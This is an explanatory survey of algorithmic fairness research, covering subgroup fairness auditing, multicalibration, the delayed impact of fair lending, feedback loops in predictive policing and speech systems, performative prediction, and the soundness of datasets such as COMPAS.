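Even checking a finished classifier for fairness is difficult when there are so many subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved that this check is essentially the same problem as *weak agnostic learning*. An agnostic learner looks for the rule in a given class that best predicts some labels, without assuming that any rule in the class is perfect. A weak agnostic learner only has to find a rule that does better than random guessing when the class contains a rule that clearly does.

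The connection appears if we treat the bank's decisions as labels and try to predict them from the protected attributes alone. In the table, half of all applicants get a loan. Guessing "approved" for men in group a and "refused" for everyone else is right for 240 of the 400 applicants, or 60%. A subgroup with an unusual approval rate therefore gives us a rule that is more accurate than a coin toss.

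The argument also works in reverse. If a rule predicts the decisions better than a coin toss, the people it predicts will be approved have a different approval rate from the rest, so one of these two groups is a subgroup that is treated unusually. An efficient auditor would therefore be an efficient learner, and vice versa.

Theorists already had strong evidence that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, no fast algorithm can audit every classifier reliably under standard assumptions in complexity theory. But logistic regression and similar methods often predict well on real data despite such results, and the equivalence means that wherever they do, they can also find mistreated subgroups.

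### A learner against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues adapted the game from an earlier workshop version of the reductions paper. Agarwal and colleagues' method keeps a penalty weight for every constraint, which is impractical with millions of subgroups. In each round of Kearns and colleagues' version, a program called the Auditor searches for the one subgroup that the average of all classifiers so far treats most unequally. A program called the Learner then trains a new classifier to minimise its errors plus penalties for the subgroups found so far.

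They gave two versions of the game. The first adds random noise to the Learner's choices and provably finishes in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially, though their formula still gives about 66 billion rounds for 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence. For their experiments they used the second version, *fictitious play*, in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour. It is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, but each round takes much less computation.

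The test used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities with 122 features each. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so always predicting "low" would be wrong 30% of the time. A false positive is a low-crime community that the classifier marks as high-crime. The Auditor could define subgroups by any weighted sum of 18 features, most of them about race.

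Most runs had settled after about 8,000 rounds. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with 12% errors and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with 21% errors and no unfairness that the Auditor could find. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), described a compromise on the same data that cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 while raising errors from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data, this shrinks a gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

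Because the Auditor relies on ordinary regression, it might miss the worst subgroup. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with only two protected features, the percentages of white and of Black residents, and examined 400 subgroups one by one. At first the classifier wrongly flagged mostly white communities more often than mostly Black ones, and 61% of the subgroups had unfairness above 0.02. By the seventh round the bias had reversed. After 1,301 rounds, no subgroup had unfairness above 0.0028.

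The follow-up also tested whether the subgroup method's extra effort is necessary by running the reductions method, which constrains each attribute separately, on four datasets. On three of them, the reductions method left much more subgroup unfairness than the subgroup method did. On the fourth, the law school data, equal rates for each attribute produced nearly equal rates for the subgroups. On the income data, the subgroup method was still fluctuating after 180,000 rounds.

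These experiments measured everything on the training data. One dataset had 396 students, and none had much more than 2,000 records. The experiments show that the game can find fair classifiers for a given dataset, but not how fair those classifiers would be for new people.

### Calibrated for every subgroup

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum had independently reached a similar idea, but they applied it to calibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) objected to equal error rates with an example about weather. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts match how often it rained. But the sunny days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second,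 which violates the condition that negative cases get the same average score. If nobody could have told the days in each city apart in advance, they argued, this difference is not discrimination.

*Multicalibration* instead makes calibration stricter. A bank can no longer satisfy it by giving everyone in a poor district the same average score if the data can identify the residents who would repay. A predictor is calibrated on a subgroup S, with tolerance α, if, after leaving out at most a share α of S, the members who receive each score v have an average true probability of repaying within α of v. It is multicalibrated on a collection of subgroups if it is calibrated on every one of them. The collection can contain any sufficiently large subgroup that a simple rule can pick out, whether or not the rule mentions a protected attribute.

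The algorithm repeatedly looks for errors and corrects them:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. For each subgroup, divide the members into narrow bands by score. In each band that is large enough, compare the average score with the share of people who repaid.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all scores in that band by the difference.
4. Repeat until no band needs correcting, then give everyone in the same band the same average score.

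Suppose 100 people in a district all have a score of 0.5, and 50 of them repay. Those 50 include 32 of the 40 people with steady jobs and 18 of the other 60. The score is calibrated for the district as a whole, but the algorithm finds the people with steady jobs and raises their scores to 0.8. The other 60 still have a score of 0.5, but only 30% of them repay, so the next pass lowers their scores to 0.3. A bank that lends at 0.6 and above would now approve 40 people instead of none.

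The loop has to end because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Shifting the scores of m people by δ reduces the total squared distance by about m × δ². In the example, the two corrections reduce it by 40 × 0.3² = 3.6 and 60 × 0.2² = 2.4. The distance cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of corrections to the order of 1/(α⁴γ), where γ is now the smallest subgroup's share of the population.

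The same argument shows why this kind of fairness reduces accuracy so little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that one can turn any model into a multicalibrated one whose average squared error is at most 6α higher. Corrections that change the scores a lot make them more accurate.

The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. The bands depend on earlier corrections, so if the algorithm keeps using the same records, its estimates can start to reflect chance. Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would require data in proportion to 1/(α⁶γ⁶). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used differential privacy to reuse one sample safely, which lowers the requirement to 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5). With α and γ both at 0.1, the factor drops from a trillion to ten million, ignoring constants. As with auditing, finding a miscalibrated subgroup in a large collection is as hard as weak agnostic learning.

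Multicalibration also takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it cannot help people whose records are wrong. It also cannot help good borrowers who look the same as their neighbours in the available data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that past discrimination may justify deliberate correction, which their definition does not provide.

### Why theorists kept using multicalibration

Multicalibration turned out to be useful for problems unrelated to protected groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives two reasons. First, a multicalibrated predictor supports nearly optimal decisions for a wide range of loss functions, so a bank can train it once and later change how much a default matters relative to a lost customer. Second, the definition is equivalent to a form of indistinguishability, in which a set of simple tests cannot distinguish real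 outcomes from those simulated from the predictor. This links multicalibration to ideas from cryptography and complexity theory.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that choosing suitable subgroups has also given researchers guarantees for populations that change after training, for combining information from several sources, and for learning from a stream of data.

In 2026, researchers showed that, for a slightly different measure of error ε, the number of examples needed for multicalibration grows roughly as 1/ε³, and that this many are enough for a finite collection of subgroups. "The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle" shows that estimating how far a given predictor is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor.

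*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the algorithm's published pseudocode corrects the scores of people in the sample but does not return a list of rules for scoring new people. To use the algorithm, a lender has to store each correction and apply them all, in order, to every new applicant.

### Three kinds of protection compared

| Method | What it guarantees | For whom | Cost in accuracy |
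|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions | Nearly equal approval or error rates | Groups listed in advance | As low as the constraint allows, and usually small in the 2018 tests |
| Subgroup fairness | Approval or false positive rates close to the overall rate, with more leeway for small subgroups | Every subgroup that a simple rule on protected attributes can define | Errors up from 12% to 16% on Communities and Crime |
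| Multicalibration | Scores that match actual outcomes | Every large enough subgroup that a simple rule on any features can define | Almost none in squared error |

Multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy because it requires only accurate scores, but accurate scores can still leave large gaps between groups in approval and error rates. Whether those gaps are acceptable depends on the decision. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering Ashkenazi patients' predicted risk to equalise error rates would harm them. The case for equal rates is stronger for loans or jobs, where historical discrimination may have shaped the outcomes themselves.

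The approaches can also be combined. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) derives classifiers from a score, with approximately equal rates across overlapping groups. The procedure resembles the reductions game but adjusts thresholds instead of training a new model, so each round is very fast. In a test on Pennsylvania census data, it worked well even with a score that had not been multicalibrated.

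### Do these methods beat simple ones?

Whether multicalibration algorithms help depends on the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran them more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two language datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups in each. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst subgroup's calibration for simple neural networks, which ordinary training had already calibrated well for most subgroups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) offers a theoretical explanation. If a subgroup's scores are off, correcting them lowers the model's average loss, so training a large network to minimise that loss should already correct them.

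The algorithms helped more with models that were initially badly calibrated and with large image and language models, but they needed careful tuning and plenty of data. Older methods such as isotonic regression, which fits one correction curve for everyone, sometimes did nearly as well with no tuning. However, these tests covered a few named subgroups per dataset, and the original definition was meant for far larger collections of subgroups.

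More recent gains are small. In one experiment in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), a new method lowered multicalibration error from 0.0060 to 0.0045, though the two results' margins of variation overlapped, and left accuracy at 92.1%. Two standard calibration methods that ignore subgroups raised the error to 0.0090 and 0.0100.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), which introduces its own post-processing method, found that fair training can be more accurate than post-processing but usually can't reach the same strict levels of fairness. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models trained on artificial records. In that study, exponentiated gradient was the only training-time method that consistently reduced disparities. It preserved accuracy well but reduced disparities less than changing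 the data or the outputs did.

Equalizing rates can also mean lowering them for the privileged group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods for reducing bias in tabular data. Depending on the method, the privileged group's rate of positive decisions fell substantially in 31% to 63% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 25% to 63%. Some of this decline is unavoidable if the number of loans or jobs is fixed, but a lower true positive rate means that more of the group's qualified members are turned away.

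Agarwal and colleagues had left open how to trade accuracy against several fairness criteria at once. Jiang and Dobriban's 2025 results on census incomes, with five groups, show that accuracy can fall sharply. A method that enforced only equality of opportunity cut the gap in true positive rates from 25 to 11 points. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 78% for the unconstrained model. They then also limited the gaps in how often positive and negative predictions were wrong, allowing about 10 points for each criterion. Accuracy fell to 57%, and the gap in approval rates doubled from 24 to 48 points. An idealised version of their method did no better, which suggests that combining the criteria caused the loss and that a better training algorithm would not have avoided it.

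## What happens to people after a decision that meets a fairness criterion?

A decision that meets a fairness criterion can still leave the group it should protect worse off, because the criterion doesn't cover the decision's later effects. In lending, for example, it applies to who gets a loan but not to how the loan affects them. Researchers modelled these effects in several papers from 2017 and 2018. The best known, "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", showed that demographic parity can lower a group's average credit score when it leads lenders to give members loans they can't repay.

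### When a loan hurts the borrower

In "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", which shared the best-paper award at ICML 2018, Liu and colleagues followed borrowers for one step after the bank's decision. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repaying raises the score by c₊ points and defaulting changes it by c₋, a negative number, so the expected change for a borrower is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x)).

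If a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, the expected change is 225ρ − 150, where ρ is the chance of repaying. A borrower with a 70% chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. A borrower breaks even on average when the chance is two thirds.

The bank's expected profit can be calculated the same way. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected profit is (5ρ − 4) times the earnings on a repaid loan, so the bank profits on average only when the probability of repayment is above 80%. Applicants between two thirds and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but the bank would lose money on them, and below two thirds both the applicant and the bank would lose on average.

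The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. A refused applicant's score stays the same.

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plotted this average change against the group's selection rate, the share of its members who get loans, and called the result the *outcome curve*. The bank lends to the safest applicants first. Here is an invented group b of 100 people:

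| Repayment chance | People | Expected change per borrower | Selection rate once they have loans | Average change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 75% | 20 | +18.75 | 40% | +14.25 |
| 60% | 20 | −15 | 60% | +11.25 |
| 50% | 20 | −37.5 | 80% | +3.75 |
| 30% | 20 | −82.5 | 100% | −12.75 |

The curve starts at zero, peaks at a selection rate of 40% and falls below zero at about 85%. It is always concave, because each new borrower is at least as risky as the one before.

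A bank that only maximises profit lends to the first 20 people, and the group gains 10.5 points on average. Compared with that benchmark, the curve has three kinds of region:

- *Relative improvement*, between 20% and about 62%, where the group gains more than it would from the profit-maximising bank.
- *Relative harm*, below 20% or between about 62% and 85%, where it still gains but by less.
- *Active harm*, above about 85%, where its average score falls.

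### What the criteria do to the group

Liu and colleagues assumed that any loan profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. They reasoned that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when the borrower repays. Under this assumption, profit maximisation never causes active harm. The assumption may fail for lenders with very high charges. If a lender could profit from loans with a 60% chance of repayment, some of its profitable loans would lower the borrower's expected score.

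Under demographic parity, the bank chooses one selection rate for both groups. It keeps raising the rate while the profit on the next borrowers in group a outweighs the loss on the next borrowers in group b. If group b makes up a share g of applicants, the bank stops where

(1 − g) × uₐ + g × u_b = 0,

or where the sum turns from positive to negative. Here uₐ and u_b are the expected profits on the next borrower in each group.

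Suppose that 90% of group a have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. The common rate, and what happens to group b, then depend on how large group b is:

| Group b's share of applicants | Common selection rate | Average change in group b | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | +14.25 | Relative improvement |
| 30% | 60% | +11.25 | Relative improvement |
| 20% | 80% | +3.75 | Relative harm |
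| 10% | 90% | −4.5 | Active harm |

Losses on a small group affect the bank's total profit less, so it accepts more bad loans there to keep its profitable loans in the large one. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if lending to group b at group a's profit-maximising rate would lower group b's average score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever group b is small enough.

Equality of opportunity can cause the same kind of harm, but it often leads the bank to lend less freely. In the example with a 10% minority, the bank would lend to 80% of group b, and the group would gain 3.75 points instead of losing 4.5. Liu and colleagues proved that such cases exist when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but different averages, repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above group b's average would still help the group.

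Neither demographic parity nor equality of opportunity is better in every setting. "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also shows that there are settings in which demographic parity helps and equality of opportunity harms. If a profit-maximising bank would lend to a smaller share of group b than of group a, imposing demographic parity never reduces lending to group b, but imposing equality of opportunity can.

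This happens when the chance of repaying varies widely within group b. Suppose 40 of its 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 60 have a 5% chance. In group a, 60 have an 85% chance and 40 have a 75% chance. The profit-maximising bank lends to the safer 40 in group b and the safer 60 in group a, which reaches 93% of the people who would repay in group b but only 63% in group a. If group b makes up 30% of applicants, the most profitable way to equalise these true positive rates is to refuse about 13 of the 40 safer borrowers in group b, who would have gained about 64 points each on average.

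### When scores are too low

A fairness criterion has more room to help group b if the bank underestimates the group, because a profit-maximising bank then lends it too little. Liu and colleagues proved that underestimation reduces lending to the group under profit maximisation and demographic parity, and under equality of opportunity with one further condition. In the first example, suppose the bank mistakes the 20 safest people in group b for 75% risks and ranks everyone else below them. It then lends to nobody in the group, so any selection rate up to about 85% would be an improvement.

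Whether real lenders make this error depends on the lender and the group. An audit of about 80,000 personal loans from a large American fintech platform found that its model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. More lending would therefore make sense as a correction for women but not for Black borrowers. The auditors found that including race and gender in the model could correct both errors.

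Fair-lending enforcement usually looks at differences in outcomes. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* argues that regulators should also check how accurately a model identifies creditworthy applicants in each group, since poor accuracy keeps them from getting credit. This would address the measurement error directly instead of only compensating for it with a fairness criterion.

As another alternative, Liu and colleagues suggested maximising the average improvement in group b's scores while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the first example, the bank would aim for the peak at 40%, or get as close as that limit allowed. Group a plays no part in this calculation. The bank needs a good estimate of how loans change people's scores, because a wrong one could lead it to lend too much or too little.

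### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues used the credit scores from the equality-of-opportunity paper to test whether the harm appears with real score distributions. They compared white non-Hispanic and Black people, weighted at 82% and 18% of the population, with the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150.

When a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, demographic parity led to so many loans to Black people that their average score fell. Equality of opportunity and profit maximisation both raised it, by similar amounts. A bank that loses ten times as much as it earns would lend only above a repayment chance of about 91%, and in this case none of the policies caused active harm. Such a bank is much more cautious than its borrowers' interests require, so a fairness criterion that makes it lend more can help them.

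The simulation probably overstates the harm, because it uses the same broad definition of default as that paper. At a score of 620, the default rate under this definition is 18%, which implies that a loan raises the borrower's score by an expected 35 points or so. The default rate on a particular new loan is only about 2%, which implies an expected gain of about 71 points. Liu and colleagues also assumed the changes of 75 and 150 points instead of estimating them. The simulation shows that demographic parity can cause active harm with realistic score distributions, but not how often it would in practice.

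### Users who leave

When people can abandon a service, its model's errors also change who is left in the training data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), a runner-up for the same award, studied this problem. Its motivating example was a speech recogniser that works well on average but badly for people with minority accents. Some of these people stop using it, so the next version has less speech in those accents to learn from and works even worse for those who remain.

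In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next as

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Rₖ is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the model performs for its members. The function ν gives the share of users who stay when the loss is Rₖ, and bₖ is the number of new users.

Two groups that start out equal in size and equally well served can still become unequal. Suppose a system outputs a single number, one group wants −1 and the other wants 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. In each round, a fraction e^(−loss) of users stays. Training to minimize average loss gives an output of 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and 37% of each group stay. If one group gains a few extra users by chance, the output moves slightly towards that group, which then keeps more of its users. Its lead grows by about 10% per round until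 the system serves only that group.

Hashimoto and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated classification task. One boundary worked well for both groups, but the best straight-line boundary for one group classified only half of the other group correctly. Ordinary training found the shared boundary at first. But in most runs, accuracy for the group that had become the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

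### Training for the worst-served users

Their remedy was *distributionally robust optimisation*. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as collected. The robust version minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data within a certain distance can produce. They measured distance by the *chi-square divergence*, the average squared difference between the new relative weights and 1.

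If every group makes up at least a share α of users, a distance of (1/α − 1)² (16 for α = 0.2) is enough to include the reweighting that keeps only one group. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as any group's loss, and reducing it lowers the upper bound on every group's loss without requiring a record of who belongs to which group.

In practice, the method needs only a small change to ordinary training. It chooses a cutoff η and minimises the average of

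[max(loss − η, 0)]².

With a cutoff of 0.95, an example with a loss of 0.9 counts as 0, one with a loss of 1.45 counts as 0.25, and one with a loss of 1.95 counts as 1. Training therefore concentrates on the people the model serves worst. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%. Accuracy for the minority was 75% even when it made up 1% of the data.

The main experiment tested an autocomplete system on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained five models in the ordinary way and five with the robust method, varying the share of African-American English tweets from 10% to 90%. Crowd workers then completed 1,000 sessions, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. In each session, a worker retyped ten tweets with the help of one model, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would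 keep using it.

The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. For the African-American English group, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly in the majority group, which ended up less satisfied than the African-American English group, perhaps because workers especially valued a system that could complete slang.

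The experiment measured real reactions to the software, but it did not observe anyone leaving a service over several rounds. The researchers also assigned workers to a dialect, so the answers show how the workers felt about typing those tweets and may not reflect how speakers of the dialect would react.

Hashimoto and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. The people with the highest losses may not belong to a group that has suffered discrimination, and the method cannot guarantee a particular fairness constraint. It is also vulnerable to bad data. A saboteur could submit examples that the model gets badly wrong, and training would treat them like data from a poorly served minority.

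### Police who find crime where they look

Predictive policing has a similar feedback problem, although it doesn't depend on anyone leaving. Software predicts where crime will occur, police patrol there, and the crimes they discover become training data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), a paper for the first FAT\* conference, modelled this as drawing coloured balls from an urn.

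An urn holds red balls, which stand for area A, and black balls, which stand for area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The goal is to send police to each area in proportion to its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run share of red balls is random rather than fixed at half, and it depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the crime rates differ even slightly, say with a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate.

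Residents also report crimes in places the police don't patrol, and including these reports in the data weakens the feedback loop without removing it. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use to compare two Oakland neighbourhoods, one of which should receive 56.7% of the patrols. If the data include only crimes that police discover, that neighbourhood ends up with all the patrols. If the data weight discovered and reported crimes equally, their formula gives it about 60%.

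The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the records from areas that police visit often. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers spend 90% of their days in the first and so discover nine times as many crimes there. If the department drops 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's, it keeps about the same number from each (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), so the second area no longer looks safer just because police seldom go there.

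They tested this on PredPol, a commercial program that models crime like earthquakes, so each incident temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. In 300 simulated years, the uncorrected program's predictions varied widely from run to run. Filtering its input brought them close to the correct ratio on average, but they remained noisy.

The proof that the correction works assumes that police discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and warned that the correction might then fail, which would leave the feedback in place. A bank that stops lending in a district faces similar feedback, because it gets no new repayment records that could correct a mistaken view of the people there.

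### Long-term rewards in the definition

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, by Shahin Jabbari and colleagues, includes later effects in its definition of fairness by comparing actions on their long-term reward, with later rewards counting for less. For example, a firm might hire from an unfamiliar group of applicants and lose some productivity at first, but end up with a stronger pool of candidates. A definition based on immediate reward alone would forbid this choice.

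The main result, that a learner fair from the start may need exponential time, comes from a chain of n situations. In each, one of k actions leads to the next situation and the others lead back to the beginning. Every situation gives the same reward, except possibly the last. Until the learner reaches the end, it can't determine whether any action is better than another, so fairness requires it to choose at random. Reaching the end then takes on the order of kⁿ steps, which with two actions is about a thousand for 10 situations and a million for 20.

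Letting the learner treat two actions as equal when their long-term rewards are close helps with the problem, but letting it favour worse actions slightly more often does not. With the first change, the required time grows only polynomially with the number of situations, but still exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter. With two actions, a horizon of about ten rounds adds a factor of roughly 2¹⁰, and a horizon of a hundred rounds adds roughly 2¹⁰⁰.

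The definition is also weak in that it forbids favouring a worse action but doesn't require favouring a better one. A firm could prefer applicants from group a whenever they were better, toss a coin whenever applicants from group b were better, and still satisfy the definition. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledged this and described their definition as a minimum requirement.

### Beyond one step

Liu and colleagues defended using a single step by noting that designers usually review a system after a certain time, and that wider economic changes may matter more over longer periods. But a single step can miss effects that decisions have before that review.

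*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) described simulation software from Google that extends the lending model to many steps. One finding was that equal true positive rates at every step need not give equal rates overall. Suppose a bank meets this criterion each year by approving 50% of repayers in both groups in the first year and 80% in the second. If group a has 100 repayers each year, the bank approves 130 of 200, or 65%, over the two years. If group b has 100 in the first year and 300 in the second, it approves 290 of 400, or 72.5%.

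Fairness criteria can also perform better over longer time spans. In some models, the groups' average repayment rates diverge when lenders maximise returns separately in each group and converge when lenders treat the groups equally. The result depends on how loans affect a population over time. If good loans help people qualify for more loans later, a small early loss can be worth accepting, but a one-step model would count that loss only as harm.

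Refusals may also affect people's scores. Liu and colleagues assumed they don't, but showed how to add such an effect. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates a bank whose applicants are linked in a social network and may stop applying if they feel unfairly treated. A model based on causal fairness kept the two groups' retention balanced and had lower long-term unfairness. Fairness is also harder to measure when applicants can leave, since a gap among those who remain can shrink just because the people treated worst have gone.

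By 2024 there was enough research on the subject for Gohar, Tang and colleagues to survey it in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of this research is that fairness in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period and may even harm the disadvantaged group. The paper also cites a 2024 result that the effects of decisions can remove the conflict between common fairness criteria. The impossibility proofs of 2016 assume that the groups' base rates are fixed, but decisions can change those rates.

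*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) likewise finds that short-term and long-term fairness need not conflict. It also discusses earlier work in which a ban on direct use of the protected attribute made long-term fairness harder to achieve. That fits the 2018 lending model, where a bank may need different thresholds for different groups to improve both groups' scores.

The active harm that Liu and colleagues found in 2018 comes from too many loans to people who are unlikely to repay. Later papers sometimes simplify this result. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) cites it instead for the claim that short-term fairness metrics can harm disadvantaged groups by denying them chances to build a credit history. Equality of opportunity can do this too, as in the example of the very unequal group.

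### Predictions that change what they predict

In the lending model, a loan changes a person's score, but the chance of repayment at a given score stays fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which Hardt also co-authored, dropped this assumption. Its opening example is a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper uses the term *performative* for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

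Let D(θ) be the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on D(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on data from D(θ) would give the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

One of their examples shows how these differ. In a version with loans, if predictions had no effect, half of all applicants would have a 70% chance of repaying and half would have a 30% chance. Suppose each prediction moves the true chance away from 50% by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%.

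1. The bank predicts 70% and 30%. Its decisions change the true chances to 74% and 26%.
2. It retrains and predicts 74% and 26%, and the chances become 74.8% and 25.2%.
3. Further retraining settles at 75% and 25%, where predictions and outcomes agree. This is the stable model.
4. The model with the lowest squared error predicts about 83% and 17%. The true chances become about 77% and 23%.

The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but they also make outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. The bank's gain in accuracy comes partly from making its riskier applicants less likely to repay. Neither stability nor optimality in this sense measures whether borrowers are better off.

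Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Under some further conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. If the response is too strong, retraining may never converge. For instance, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, a retrained model will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

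Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may not be good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can also be multicalibrated for the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk. A bank could therefore pass a calibration check in every district even if its own interest rates had caused many of the defaults it predicted.

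## Which datasets did early fairness research rely on, and how sound were they?

Early fairness researchers tested their methods mostly on three datasets: American income records from 1994, risk scores of defendants in one Florida county, and German bank loans from the 1970s. All three have serious faults, so many claims about how much accuracy models lose when they are made fair are unreliable. The faults don't affect the theorems from 2016 to 2018.

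Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops for fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021. They found 558 articles and documented 226 datasets. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article, while nine appeared in ten or more. These were the top three:

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Usual task | Articles |
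|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census survey, March 1994 | 48,842 people, 14 features | Predict whether income exceeds $50,000 | 118 |
| COMPAS | Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | 7,214 people in the two-year file | Predict a new arrest within two years | 81 |
| German Credit | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | 1,000 loans, 20 features | Predict repayment | 35 |

Adult appeared in about a fifth of all the articles. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists the reductions paper from ICML 2018 among those that used Adult, along with two NIPS 2017 papers, "Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention" and "Fair Clustering Through Fairlets". The papers on equality of opportunity and delayed impact used credit scores instead. Communities and Crime, which Kearns and colleagues used for their subgroup experiments, was the fourth most used dataset,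 with 26 articles.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In its May 2016 investigation "Machine Bias", the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. The vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), disputed the analysis.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. For its main error analysis, it dropped people with less than two years of information, which left 7,214. It treated a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

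| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared people with the same outcome. Among those with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher score. Northpointe compared people with the same prediction. Among those with a higher score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so a higher score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

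Both calculations use the 805 Black defendants who had a higher score but no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, and Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 with a higher score. Each calculated its chosen quantity correctly, and the impossibility theorems explain why a better score could not simply have equalised both rates across racial groups.

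### A mistake in the file

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year file contains too many people who reoffended. ProPublica had kept everyone it could follow for two years, plus everyone with a new arrest within two years. Its records ended on 1 April 2016, so a person scored after 1 April 2014 could get into the file only through a new arrest. The file includes 998 such people, and removing them lowers the share with a new arrest within two years from 45.1% to 36.2%.

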